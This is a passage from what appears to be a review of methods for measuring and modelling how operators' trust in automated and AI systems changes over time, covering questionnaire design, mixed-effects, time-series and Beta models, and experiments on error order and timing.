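Mezzacappa and colleagues gave trust questionnaires to eleven members of a platoon during a three-week Army exercise. The soldiers answered them before training on an armed drone, after training, after the platoon's missions and after the company's missions. These four waves can separate the effect of training from that of the missions, but they can't show whether trust fell and recovered during the platoon's missions.

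### How repeated questions affect the answers

Asking people about trust may change how they treat the machine. *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, which concerns repeated questions about emotions, explains that such questions make people monitor what they are asked about. People who know which question is coming may also change their behaviour in advance. An operator who has to rate a display every 45 seconds may check it more carefully than one who is not asked. If so, the crews in the study will be more vigilant than those who eventually use the system.

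Asking less often may not solve this. People in that study became clearer about their emotions over time, however often the researchers prompted them. So comparing frequent questions with infrequent ones could miss an effect that both produce. It would be safer to leave some crews unquestioned until the end and compare their use of the machine with that of the questioned crews.

People also repeat their earlier answers. In Hartzler and colleagues' study, the latest rating stayed on the screen, and participants could keep it with a single key press. This is quick, but an unchanged rating could mean either that trust is steady or that the participant is busy. Repetition might also partly explain why the ratings in Scielzo and Lin's study barely changed mid-mission. Hiding the previous answer would help a little but slow responses.

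The full checklist makes some careless answers easy to spot. Wright and colleagues removed records that gave the same answer to all 12 items, because someone who rates a system as equally deceptive and reliable probably isn't reading the questions. This and other checks removed 101 of 604 records from six studies, 95 of them from one study that gave the checklist 22 times. Fatigue may explain some of those removals, but some of the records came from stand-ins for missing participants, and a study that gave the checklist 17 times lost only 2 of its 111 records.

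Missing records may be a bigger problem. About 35 per cent of possible records were missing from the dataset for the two studies that gave the checklist 17 and 22 times, compared with 4 per cent for the four studies that gave it two to four times. Wright and colleagues don't explain the difference, but anyone using the full checklist 20 times should expect gaps. The three-item scale should reduce them, but it loses the check for careless answers, because all three statements are favourable and an attentive person might well give the same answer to each.

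### Testing whether a scale keeps its meaning

Experience can change what a trust rating means. In the first week, an operator may give a decision aid a 5 because nothing has gone wrong yet. Six months later, the same operator may know a dozen ways it fails and still give it a 5 because they know when to check it.

A questionnaire has measurement invariance over time if it measures the same thing in the same way at every wave. Without it, scores may change because people understand the questions differently. *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS* cites research in which several widely used depression scales failed invariance tests.

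The test treats a person's answer to each item as a sum:

answer = baseline + weight × trust + error

Researchers fit a series of increasingly strict models to the answers from all the waves:

- **Configural invariance:** the same items group together at every wave.
- **Metric invariance:** each item also has the same weight at every wave. Researchers can then study whether people keep their rank order and what predicts change, as *Developmental Dynamics of General and School-Subject-Specific Components of Academic Self-Concept, Academic Interest* explains.
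- **Scalar invariance:** each item also has the same baseline at every wave. Comparing average scores between waves requires this.

If a stricter model fits the data much worse than the one before it, that level of invariance fails. *Assessing Callous-Unemotional Traits Across Early Adolescence* gives an example with an 11-item questionnaire and more than 700 young people at each of two waves. The comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit, fell by 0.002 at the metric step, within the usual limit of 0.01, but by 0.051 at the scalar step. The weights were therefore stable but the baselines were not, so a change in the average score could have been an artefact.

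Suppose operators' trust in an aid stays the same, but they become stricter about what counts as "reliable" and their answers to that item drop by 0.6. Their average falls by 0.2 on the three-item scale and by 0.05 on the 12-item checklist. A test that compares changes across items can detect this because one item has moved without the others. If operators became equally strict about every item, the scale would pass the test and the researcher would report a loss of trust. The test can't be used on a single-item measure because it needs other items for comparison. Researchers can partially check for changing standards by having operators rate the same written description of an imaginary machine at every wave. If those ratings drift, the operators' standards have probably changed.

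Most military panels are too small to test for invariance. Researchers will have to rely on evidence from larger groups of similar people or state that they are assuming invariance.

### One score or two

Researchers also need to know how many things a scale measures. Wright and colleagues pooled checklist answers from six US Army Research Laboratory studies in which people worked with an autonomous agent to find targets in a simulation. They used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. They ran it once on the first record from each of 91 people, and again on all 503 records, including repeated submissions.

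Both analyses produced two factors, one for the five distrust items and one for the seven trust items. After Wright and colleagues reverse-scored the distrust items, the factors correlated at 0.69 in the single records and 0.56 in the full set. The factors are clearly related, but not closely enough for one to replace the other. The last item, about familiarity with the system, fitted poorly.

Other work also provides good evidence for two factors, but there is less agreement about what they mean. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), an online study with 1,485 participants, found that one factor did not fit the data and that two fit better. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* also found two factors, but warns that they may be an artefact of the reverse-scored items and still supports using the combined score to measure trust.

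A combined score can hide differences in trust and distrust. Suppose one operator averages 5 on the trust items and 3 on the distrust items. Reversing the 3 gives 5, so the combined score is (7 × 5 + 5 × 5) / 12 = 5.0. Another operator averages 6 on trust and 4.4 on distrust, which reverses to 3.6, so the combined score is also (7 × 6 + 5 × 3.6) / 12 = 5.0. The second operator trusts the machine more and is also warier of it. If trust and distrust both rose over six months, the combined score might not change.

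Wright and colleagues scored trust and distrust separately for a study in which 20 people worked with a target-recognition agent under four conditions. The combined score was significantly lower when participants had to fill in the agent's missing reasoning themselves than when the agent showed them what it had learned from their input. Average trust was 4.50 in the first of those conditions and 5.16 in the second, a difference that just missed significance. Average distrust was 2.55 and 2.14, which did not differ significantly. Splitting the score suggested that the difference was mainly in trust, but also made it harder to detect. A longitudinal study should therefore keep every item, report both subscales, and add the combined score for comparison with older work.

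The 503 records are weaker evidence about change over time than they appear, because they come from the same small group of people and two of the six studies supplied 322 of them. The analysis also mixes differences between people with changes within each person. It shows that the two factors still appear when repeated answers are included, but it does not test invariance, so the meaning of the factors might still change between the first week and the sixth month.

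### Ratings and behaviour among Army aviators

Even a good questionnaire may be a poor guide to what people do. Ranes and colleagues found that trust did not predict how long their 17 Army aviators left the automation on (all p > .48). They also looked separately at delegation (switching the automation on unprompted) and compliance (switching it on after a prompt). Neither general propensity to trust nor the checklist score predicted either behavior (p = .39 to .99).

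Task type and workload did predict use. The delegation chart shows 59 instances out of 68 for managing resources and 51 for tracking a target, but only 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring systems. Compliance rose with workload, with an average workload rating of 20.8 when aviators followed a prompt and 15.9 when they didn't.

Ranes and colleagues conclude that questionnaires alone can't predict how aviators will use automation. That seems right, but the study can't show that trust has no effect on use. With one score per person and 17 people, an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study this size would produce a significant result only about one time in five. Having four trials per person helps somewhat but doesn't make up for the small sample.

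The design was also much better suited to finding an effect of task type than an effect of trust. Every aviator did all four tasks in every trial, which gave 272 combinations of aviator, trial and task to compare. Only 17 people rated their trust, and their ratings differed considerably. The checklist also gave one score per trial, while the aviators made separate decisions about four tasks, so an aviator who trusted the automation with tracking but not with the radio could not report that. Other studies have found a link between trust and behavior. Ficke and colleagues, for example, describe a simulated military escort task in which participants' tendency to override the machine correlated with the trust they reported.

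A longitudinal study should record behaviour alongside trust ratings because either can change without the other. A crew may keep using a machine it trusts less because it has no choice, and a change in workload or the mix of tasks may reduce use without affecting ratings. The most useful things to record are when people switch the machine on or off, whether they follow or check its advice, and how long they take to respond. Each record needs a time stamp, the workload and what the machine was doing, so that researchers can tell whether a drop in use followed a fault or a period of low workload.

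Software logs can supply most of this without interrupting anyone. Mezzacappa and colleagues added body cameras and audio recorders, whose recordings can capture soldiers' reasons as well as their actions but take far longer to analyse. Body sensors are riskier. Scielzo and Lin lost much of their data from wrist sensors, partly because the simulator's metal shell blocked the wireless signal.

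## Turning repeated ratings into trajectories: the statistical models

Repeated ratings and software logs produce a long table in which each row gives a person, a time, a trust rating and what the machine had just done. A statistical model turns those rows into a trajectory for each person. The choice of model depends mainly on how many ratings each person gave, because a method that works well with 100 ratings per person can be useless with four.

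### Growth models

A growth model fits a line to each person's ratings, with its own starting level and slope. To allow for a trust violation, the analyst adds a drop when it happens and a change of slope afterwards:

rating = (*b*₀ + *u*₀) + (*b*₁ + *u*₁) × time + (*b*₂ + *u*₂) × after + (*b*₃ + *u*₃) × time since + error

"After" is 0 before the violation and 1 from then on, and "time since" counts the sessions since it happened. The *b* terms, called fixed effects, are the group averages for the starting level, the slope, the drop (a negative number) and the change in slope. The *u* terms, called random effects, are how far one person differs from those averages. A model with both is called a mixed-effects model. Researchers can use the ratings, their times and the date of the violation to estimate the average path, how much people vary around it, and a path for each person.

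For example, suppose average trust starts at 4.0 on a seven-point scale and rises by 0.1 per session. A fault after session 10 lowers it by 1.5, and from then on it rises by only 0.05 per session (*b*₃ = −0.05). Average trust is 5.0 just before the fault and 3.5 just after it, and takes 30 sessions to return to 5.0. An otherwise average operator whose *u*₂ is +1.0 loses only half a point and recovers in 10 sessions.

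The separate slope matters because trust may not recover as fast as it first grew. In the driving experiment reported in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), participants regained trust after a period of poor performance more slowly than they had first built it. A single slope would have averaged the two speeds. Alarcon, Jessup and Capiola, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, used growth models with breaks of this kind to study trust and suspicion towards a human or robot partner in a maze task. They found that trust fell when the partner behaved in an untrustworthy way.

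Ordinary regression is unsuitable for repeated ratings because it treats every rating as independent, and two ratings by one person usually resemble each other. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* used a mixed model for this reason. Its 1,104 ratings came from 138 people, who each judged eight scenarios. If stable differences between people accounted for half of the variation, those ratings would measure average trust as precisely as 1,104 / (1 + 7 × 0.5) ≈ 245 independent ratings. An ordinary regression would then give a margin of error less than half the correct width.

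The model requires the analyst to know both when the break happened and why, a condition that *Modeling Discontinuous and Nonlinear Change* quotes from a standard textbook. Software logs can date a fault, but they can't show whether the crew noticed it. If half the operators noticed and their ratings fell by two points, while the other half noticed nothing, the average drop is one point, even though no operator's rating fell by that amount. The *u*₂ terms help, but the usual model assumes that they cluster around the average rather than form two separate groups.

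A straight line can also predict ratings beyond the end of the scale. If trust starts at 4.0 and rises by 0.1 per session, the line reaches the maximum of 7 after 30 sessions and then keeps rising. This rarely matters over a few waves, but over a hundred trials the analyst will need a curve that flattens.

### Differences between people and change within a person

Mixed models can also answer the wrong question if the analyst is careless about predictors. Suppose operators who see more faults trust a decision aid less. Faults may lower trust, or one squadron may have both worse hardware and a more sceptical culture. To separate the two possibilities, the analyst splits each week's fault count into the operator's own average and that week's difference from it:

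rating = (*b*₀ + *u*₀) + *B* × operator's average faults + *W* × (this week's faults − operator's average) + error

*B* compares operators with one another, while *W* shows what happens to the same operator in a week with more faults than usual. Trainers and designers normally need *W*. The two can differ completely, as in an example from QuantDev's statistics tutorial *OMNI MLM*, which uses simulated cognitive test scores from eight people of different ages. Pooling all the scores gives a fall of 0.52 points per year of age, but the average within-person slope is 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. An analyst who read the pooled figure as the effect of ageing would report a decline that, on average, did not occur within individuals.

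*W* is still not proof of cause, because a week with many faults may also have a heavy workload, which can lower trust too.

### Models in which trust depends on its previous value

Growth models describe how trust moves with time. Time-series models describe how it moves from one rating to the next, given what the machine did in between. Lee and Moray's 1992 model of trust in a simulated pasteurisation plant is the ancestor of most of them:

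trust now = *φ*₁ × previous trust + *A*₁ × (performance now + *φ*₂ × previous performance) + *A*₂ × (fault now + *φ*₃ × previous fault) + noise

Performance was the plant's output divided by its input, and the fault term recorded whether a fault occurred on that trial. *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the weights on performance and faults, and the *φ* terms set how much carries over from the trial before. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) reports that Lee and Moray first tried regressions on current performance and faults alone, which left out any carryover from earlier trials. The reviewers object that the newer equation doesn't explain why the influences should add up, and that it suits only tasks with separate measures of performance and faults.

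Gao and Lee later proposed a simpler form, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also set out:

trust now = (1 − *s*) × previous trust + *s* × belief in the machine's capability + noise

On each trial, trust moves a fraction *s* of the way towards what the operator believes the machine can do. With *s* = 0.2, if an operator's trust is 0.80 and their belief drops to 0.30, trust falls to 0.70, then 0.62, then 0.56. Gao and Lee gave self-confidence an equation of the same form and treated the difference between trust and self-confidence as the preference for using the automation. This helps explain reliance, but researchers have to measure or assume the operator's belief.

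Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, used a more flexible method called ARIMAX. It starts with a regression on outside influences, here the machine's capability, and then models the part of trust that the regression leaves unexplained, *η*:

trust now = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + … + *β*ₖ*x*ₖ + *η*

change in *η* = *φ* × previous change in *η* + new error + *θ* × previous error

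The *x* terms are the outside influences. The *φ* term carries over part of the last change, and the *θ* term corrects for the last error. Analysts can add terms for earlier changes and errors, and Dekarske and colleagues' final model had two *φ* terms and three *θ* terms.

Eighty people each did 63 trials in which they counted odd-looking circles in a hidden grid, with help from a software searcher that reported 20, 50 or 100 per cent of those it found. For 42 people the searcher's capability changed from trial to trial. For the other 38 it stayed the same for 21 trials at a time. The table gives the typical error in predicting the next rating, on a scale from 0 to 1.

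| Model | Error when capability changed every trial | Error when capability changed every 21 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on capability alone | 0.097 | 0.062 |
| ARIMAX fitted to the every-trial group | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| ARIMAX fitted to the 21-trial group | 0.094 | 0.048 |

Each ARIMAX model beat plain regression on the group it was fitted to. On the other group, one model was barely better than regression and the other was slightly worse. These results give little support for Dekarske and colleagues' conclusion that the method generalises, and they acknowledge that the model for the 21-trial group may be overfitted. Everyone in a group also saw the trials in the same order, so the time terms could reflect that order as well as people's memory of earlier trials. Dekarske and colleagues themselves link the strong carry-over terms in the every-trial group to cycles in the study design.

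The small errors are also almost certainly for predictions of each group's average. Capability explained only 18 and 20 per cent of the variation in individual ratings, so errors in predicting those ratings would be around 0.3. A method that predicts a group's average to within 0.05 may not help predict one operator's ratings.

As usually fitted, all these models use the same coefficients for good and bad performance. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, dropped that restriction. Their 51 participants supervised simulated robots searching for survivors and pressed a button whenever their trust rose or fell. The model has one set of coefficients for periods when the robots find survivors faster than their long-run rate and another for slower periods. In the version fitted to all participants, the weight on performance was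 13.6 in slower periods and 11.1 in faster ones, a mild asymmetry. Adding a second earlier trust value hardly changed the predictions, which suggests that one is enough, at least over a few minutes.

### The Beta model

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) proposed a model simple enough to work out by hand. It represents a person's trust with two running totals, *α* for good experience and *β* for bad. Each success adds a fixed amount *w*ˢ to *α*, and each failure adds *w*ᶠ, also fixed, to *β*. Predicted trust is *α* / (*α* + *β*), which always lies between 0 and 1. The model uses the Beta distribution, a family of curves on that interval, to describe how far actual ratings scatter around the prediction.

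Take an operator who starts with totals of 6 and 4, and let a success add 1 and a failure add 3.

| Event | *α* | *β* | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| After 10 successes | 16 | 4 | 0.80 |
| After 1 failure | 16 | 7 | 0.70 |
| After 12 more successes | 28 | 7 | 0.80 |

At a trust of 0.80, it takes 12 successes to offset one failure, although a failure has only three times the weight of a success. At that level *α* is four times *β*, so adding 3 to *β* means adding 12 to *α* to restore the ratio. At a trust of 0.50, three successes would offset one failure.

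If the machine's reliability *r* stays constant, trust settles at *rw*ˢ / (*rw*ˢ + (1 − *r*)*w*ᶠ). With 90 per cent reliability and the weights above, that is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. The starting totals have no effect in the long run because new experience outweighs them.

The same failure lowers trust much less after a long record of successes. After 100 successes the totals are 106 and 4, and trust is 0.964. A failure changes the totals to 106 and 7, which lowers trust to 0.938. This loss of 0.026 is smaller than the 0.104 lost after ten successes because adding 3 to a total of 110 changes the proportions less than adding 3 to a total of 20. Returning to 0.964 takes 80 more successes. In this model, an experienced operator loses little trust after a failure but needs many successes to regain it fully.

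To fit the model, an analyst needs the machine's record of successes and failures and at least some trust ratings. The method starts with values of *α*, *β* and the two weights that were typical of earlier participants, and adjusts them as the new person's ratings come in. Guo and Yang tested it on 39 people who had each done 100 trials of a drone surveillance task. Given a person's first ten ratings and then every tenth one, the model had an average error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version of Lee and Moray's model had an error of 0.101, and another model, Optimo, had 0.139. The comparison is a little unfair to Optimo, which normally also uses the operator's behaviour. Guo and Yang left that out to give all three models the same inputs.

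In the same tests, asking for a rating after every second trial cut the error to 0.059, while asking only after every 25th raised it to 0.085. Lengthening the initial run of ratings from 10 to 40 lowered the error only from 0.072 to 0.068. Asking occasionally throughout is therefore a better use of people's patience than asking many questions at the start.

### Whether real operators behave this way

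Some of the model's predictions fit well. Guo and Yang report that most participants' trust fluctuated early on and then settled. It is less clear whether a failure carries three times the weight of a success.

In a 2021 experiment with 75 people, Yang and colleagues measured how trust in a decision aid changed after each recommendation. On a 100-point scale, trust rose by 1.2 to 1.9 points after a correct recommendation and fell by 3.7 to 5.0 after a wrong one. The falls were about three times as large as the rises, but equal weights for successes and failures would also produce larger falls when trust is high, because it has more room to fall than to rise. At a trust of 70, for example, a failure with the same weight as a success moves trust 70 / 30 = 2.3 times as far.

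The final ratings are a better check. The table compares them with the Beta model's predictions after 40 trials, using the starting totals of 6 and 4.

| Aid's reliability | Predicted, failure weighs 3 | Predicted, failure weighs 1 | Participants' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

At 80 and 90 per cent reliability, participants were close to the equal-weight prediction. At 70 per cent, they were about halfway between that prediction and the one that gives failures a weight of 3. Different starting totals would change the comparison somewhat, but a weight of 3 looks too high. Equal weights probably understate the effect of failures, though, since Guo and Yang found that failures weighed more than successes for most of their participants.

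The Beta model's most important prediction for a military user is that a failure after 100 straight successes reduces trust only slightly, and these experiments can't test it. Their machines were right 70 to 90 per cent of the time and failed early and often, so no participant saw a long run of successes before the first failure. Lee and Moray's participants came closer, with a first pump failure on trial 26, and their trust dropped sharply. An operator who has never seen a system fail may believe that it can't, and the first failure would end that belief, an effect for which the Beta model has no term.

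The Beta model also has no term for the severity of a failure. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points when it led a participant to abandon a correct answer and by 3.7 points when the participant kept that answer. The model counts one failure in both cases. It would also count one failure whether a drone lost its signal for a second or fired on the wrong vehicle.

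Guo and Yang acknowledge that the model assumes a machine of constant ability, and software updates break that assumption. If an update reduces the machine's success rate to one half, the model predicts that the trust of the operator with totals of 106 and 4 will take 102 more trials to fall to 0.50. Real operators would presumably notice sooner. A simple remedy is to multiply both totals by, say, 0.95 before adding each trial's result, so that older trials count for less. Over a long perfect record, *α* then levels off at 20, and one failure lowers trust by about 0.14 however long the record is. Gao and Lee's equation discounts old experience in a similar way.

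*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) argues more broadly that recent trust models assume a particular form of equation and that nobody has systematically checked them against the pooled results of earlier experiments. This criticism helps justify the simulation the paper proposes, but it is fair. A good fit to 39 people in one drone task is only early evidence for a model.

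### Sorting people into types

The Beta model fitted some of Guo and Yang's participants badly, and they used the misfit to sort people into types. They gave each person two scores, the model's prediction error and the average logarithm of the person's trust ratings. They then applied k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups so that each point lies near the centre of its group. It produced three types:

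- **Bayesian decision makers** adjusted their trust roughly as the model predicts.
- **Oscillators** had trust that kept swinging up and down.
- **Disbelievers** had trust that stayed very low whatever the machine did.

Chung and Yang found the same three types among 130 people whose threat detector was right only 62 to 70 per cent of the time. There were 91 Bayesian decision makers (70 per cent), 25 disbelievers (19 per cent) and 14 oscillators (11 per cent). Disbelievers followed the detector without checking in 18 per cent of trials, compared with 42 per cent for Bayesian decision makers and 40 per cent for oscillators. Disbelievers also did worse at the other half of the task, keeping a drifting circle on target, probably because checking took them away from it.

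The disbelievers look like a real group. The oscillators are less clearly a real group, because a large prediction error defines them. Anyone the Beta model predicts badly can be classed as an oscillator, including a person who reacts strongly to severe failures or one who marks the scale carelessly.

Other methods sort people into different types. Williams and colleagues grouped people by how strongly their trust carried over from moment to moment in good and bad spells. They classed 59 per cent as ambivalent, 33 per cent as pessimistic (quick to lose trust and slow to gain it) and 8 per cent as optimistic (the reverse). These percentages match 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, so two of the 51 participants seem to be missing. The team chose three groups because using more produced groups of one person. In the pessimistic group, the fitted weights on performance were negative, so better performance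 lowers predicted trust, which is psychologically implausible.

Types could still be useful for prediction. Williams and colleagues fitted their models to each person's first session and tested them on the second. Models for the pessimistic and optimistic groups had smaller worst-case errors than models fitted to individuals. They attribute this to the individual models overfitting a single session. Pooling similar people is a sensible way to reduce overfitting, but the comparison uses the largest error in each set, and a group of four is less likely than a group of 49 to include someone very unpredictable.

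Knowing a person's type before they use the machine would help. Chung and Yang measured 28 personal characteristics beforehand and found that seven differed between the types. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less of automation. Oscillators scored higher on extraversion, intellect, positive mood and "masculinity", which here means a belief in distinct gender roles. With 28 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, one or two differences should appear by chance, and none of the seven would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

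A decision tree built on the seven characteristics identified people's types with 70.0 per cent accuracy. Labelling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would have been equally accurate, since 91 of the 130 people were of that type. The tree reportedly identified 88 per cent of disbelievers and 100 per cent of oscillators. Chung and Yang say they tested it on a held-out fifth of the sample, about 26 people, but no whole number out of 26 gives 70.0 per cent. The three figures match the full sample exactly (91 of 130, 22 of 25 and 14 of 14), so they may include the people used to build the tree. If so, the tree also mislabelled 36 of the 91 Bayesian decision makers, and about half of the people it flagged as unusual were not. These results do not justify using the tree to select or exclude military operators.

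### The area under the curve

Sometimes a researcher needs a single number per person, for instance to compare two versions of a display. In 2017, Yang and colleagues recommended the average area under the trust curve. To calculate it, the researcher multiplies the mean of each pair of neighbouring ratings by the time between them, adds up the results and divides by the total time. In the earlier example of a drone that lost its signal, crew B's six ratings were 5.0, 5.0, 3.0, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.0. If they are equally spaced, the average area is 21 / 5 = 4.2.

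That is more informative than the final rating of 5.0, because it shows that something lowered trust along the way. But a crew that gave 4.2 every day would get the same score as one whose trust fell steadily from 5.2 to 3.2, and it is the second crew that needs attention. The area also doesn't measure whether trust matched the machine's performance at any point.

Uneven spacing between ratings can also distort the area under the curve. If a crew gives 20 ratings in a five-day exercise and one more two months later, more than nine-tenths of the area lies under the straight line across the gap, when no ratings were collected. In a measurement-burst study, it is better to calculate the area separately for each exercise.

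### Four waves or a hundred trials

A small mixed-effects model suits a study with four waves. A violation between the second and third waves leaves two ratings on each side. Giving each person their own level, slope, drop and new slope would mean estimating four quantities from four ratings, which leaves no data for estimating error. A safer model uses common slopes for everyone and lets only the starting level vary between people, or the level and the drop if the group is large. When the waves mark events, such as the end of training and the end of a mission, omitting the slopes and estimating an average for each wave is often clearer. Time-series models are not feasible with four ratings, which contain only three changes, and neither is sorting people into types. The Beta model could use a log of every success and failure between waves, but its estimates of four unknowns per person would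 depend almost entirely on data from earlier participants.

With 100 trials and a clear success or failure on each, the Beta model is a good place to start. It has only four parameters, its predictions stay within the rating scale, and it uses the machine's record, which a growth model based on time alone leaves out. If performance is a matter of degree, or the machine changes during the study, a time-series model is the better choice, and one earlier rating plus separate weights for good and bad performance will probably be enough. If the question is how far trust fell after one fault, a growth model with a break at the fault gives the most direct answer, provided that the analyst accounts for the similarity of neighbouring ratings and fits the model to a few dozen trials around the fault. Analysts should judge any of these models by how well it predicts the ratings of people whose data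 were not used to fit it.

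## How trust forms in the first hours of use

Operators form an opinion of a machine before they use it, based on stories, a briefing or experience with something similar in another unit. During the first hours of use, they start to judge it by its performance instead. How far they do so seems to depend on the order in which the machine performs well and badly, and on whether anyone tells them when it was wrong.

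### What people bring before first contact

In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) use the term "imported information" for what people already believe when they join a team. It includes stereotypes about a type of machine, certificates from bodies they trust, and earlier dealings with the organisation that provides the machine. A soldier may trust a new robot because the last three things the same branch issued worked well. That is a reasonable guess, but it is based on evidence about the branch rather than the robot.

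Training can change these expectations. Webb and Hunt recommend "trust priming", which means explaining before a mission how a robot makes its decisions and where it is likely to fail. They cite an experiment in which describing a chatbot to people in advance affected how trustworthy they found it. They don't know whether such training works best hours, days or weeks ahead. An honest briefing might also lower trust, which would be an improvement if rumours had led people to expect too much of the machine.

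Trust can change quickly once people see how a system performs. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* tested signals that automated vehicles display to pedestrians. Average trust was 4.75 before participants had encountered the signals, 5.32 after they had seen them work reliably and 4.04 after some had malfunctioned. Without the first rating, a researcher would have seen the 1.28-point fall but not that trust ended 0.71 points below where it began. The malfunctions always came last, so it is unclear whether they would have lowered trust more or less at the start.

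### Swift trust

Some teams have no time to build trust from experience. A rescue crew may get an unfamiliar robot on the way to a collapsed building, and a headquarters may receive staff from five units and a new planning tool in the same week. People in such teams often cooperate as if they already trusted one another, which researchers call swift trust. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025) describes it as provisional, inherently fragile trust based on cues such as a system's role and apparent competence.

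It is plausible that swift trust is fragile, since it isn't based on a record of good performance. But the idea comes from research on human teams, and Webb and Hunt note that there have been few real experiments with several mobile robots. They expect swift trust to matter more as people meet a wider variety of robots and have less time to get to know each one.

Because of swift trust, researchers running a longitudinal study may learn very little about the machine from a high first rating. Asking crews to rate their trust before first contact with the machine, and to say what the rating is based on, would at least show whether they trust it because they have heard good things or because they have no choice.

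### When an aid gets better or worse

If early experience has a lasting effect, two people who see the same total performance in a different order should end up with different levels of trust. Rittenberg and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *Human Factors* in 2024. With advice from an automated aid, 98 participants judged whether blue or orange was more common in images split 51 to 49 between the two colours. For one group the aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent over 300 trials, in steps of ten points every 50 trials, and for the other it fell from 100 to 50 per cent. Participants rated their trust every ten trials, and nobody told them whether they or the aid had been right.

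Trust fell in both groups. In the group whose aid was getting worse, it held up for a while and then declined, as one would expect. In the group whose aid was getting better, it declined steadily, and it didn't rise even in the last 50 trials, when the aid made no mistakes.

Rittenberg and colleagues then gave 49 new people an aid that started at 70 per cent reliability, reached 100 per cent in the fourth block and stayed there. This time trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. They concluded that people should start using automation only once it is around 70 per cent reliable. That may be good advice, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because the 49 people were recruited later, not randomly assigned to their aid. They also trusted their 70 per cent aid less in the first block than the earlier group had trusted its 50 per cent aid, so their trust had more room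 to rise.

Two follow-ups with 80 people each used nearly the same task and got different results. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked participants for their own answer before showing them the aid's advice. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) gave participants the correct answer after every trial.

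| Version of the task | Trust when the aid improved from 50% to 100% | Trust when the aid worsened from 100% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Advice before the image, no feedback | Fell steadily | Held up, then fell |
| Own answer before the advice, no feedback | No clear change | No clear change, at about the same level |
| Feedback after every trial | No clear change | No clear change, at a higher level |

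The version with feedback gives the strongest evidence that first impressions last to the end of a session. People who had started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout, and the gap did not detectably close. By the last block, their aid was no better than chance, while the other group's was perfect. By then, each group had seen about 225 correct recommendations and 75 wrong ones, so the Beta model, which only adds up successes and failures, would predict equal trust. A model that discounts older experience would predict more trust in the aid that had improved, but people trusted that aid less.

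The analysis seems to have treated each person's six block averages as independent, which exaggerates how certain the difference is. Even if the six averages together carried no more information than one, a difference this large would still be unlikely to arise by chance (p of about 0.03). But the 2024 follow-up found no sign of an order effect on trust (p = .82 for the difference between the groups). An unreliable start can lower trust for 300 trials, but it is not clear under what conditions this happens.

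Part of the difficulty is that people without feedback can judge the aid only by how often it agrees with them. Someone who is right 65 per cent of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the aid's, will agree with a perfect aid on 65 per cent of trials and with a useless one, which is right half the time, on 50 per cent. A fifty-point difference in accuracy therefore produces only a fifteen-point difference in agreement, and the perfect aid appears to be wrong about a third of the time.

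Reliance behaved differently from trust. Holland and colleagues measured how often participants switched to the aid's answer after disagreeing with it. This rate tended to rise as the aid improved and fall as it got worse. Neither trend was significant on its own, but the difference between the groups was. Participants may have responded this way without noticing that the aid had changed. When a perfect aid disagrees with someone, that person is always wrong, and people who are wrong are often less sure of themselves, which could be enough to make them switch more often.

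### One error, early or late

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) studied how a single error by an AI system affects trust. They showed 364 people 14 images that the system had classified, and asked them to imagine they were either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. For some participants, the system made no errors. For the others, it wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point, and the error was either severe or minor. Participants rated their trust once, at the end, on a five-point scale.

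Severe errors on the last image reduced trust the most. Trust averaged 2.72 after these errors, compared with 3.35 after minor errors on the last image. In the military scenario, trust was 0.85 points lower after a severe final error than after no error. Participants who saw an error first sometimes wrote that they had regained trust in the system because it got everything else right.

This finding is compatible with a lasting first impression, though the two seem opposed. A person who sees one early error and then 13 correct answers has good reason to forgive the error, but someone who spends 50 trials with an aid that is right half the time may stop paying attention to it and miss the improvement.

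The evidence for the timing effect is also weaker than the headline result suggests. Across both levels of severity, average trust was 3.11 after an early error and 3.01 after a late one. The paper's list of significant differences does not include the most relevant comparison, a severe first error against a severe last one. The paper also does not show that the military setting made people less forgiving. The equivalent drop in the social media scenario was 0.55 points and not significant, but with about 23 people in each condition, the two drops could easily be the same size.

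The larger problem, common to studies that take a single rating at the end of a session, is that people who saw the error last had no time to recover before giving their rating. Freel and colleagues therefore can't tell whether a late error does more lasting harm or is merely more recent. Showing ten more correct images and then taking a second rating would have helped. Similarly, in acceptance trials, a fault on the final afternoon could lead to the rejection of a system that would have passed if the same fault had occurred on the first morning.

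### Ten missions with a synthetic pilot

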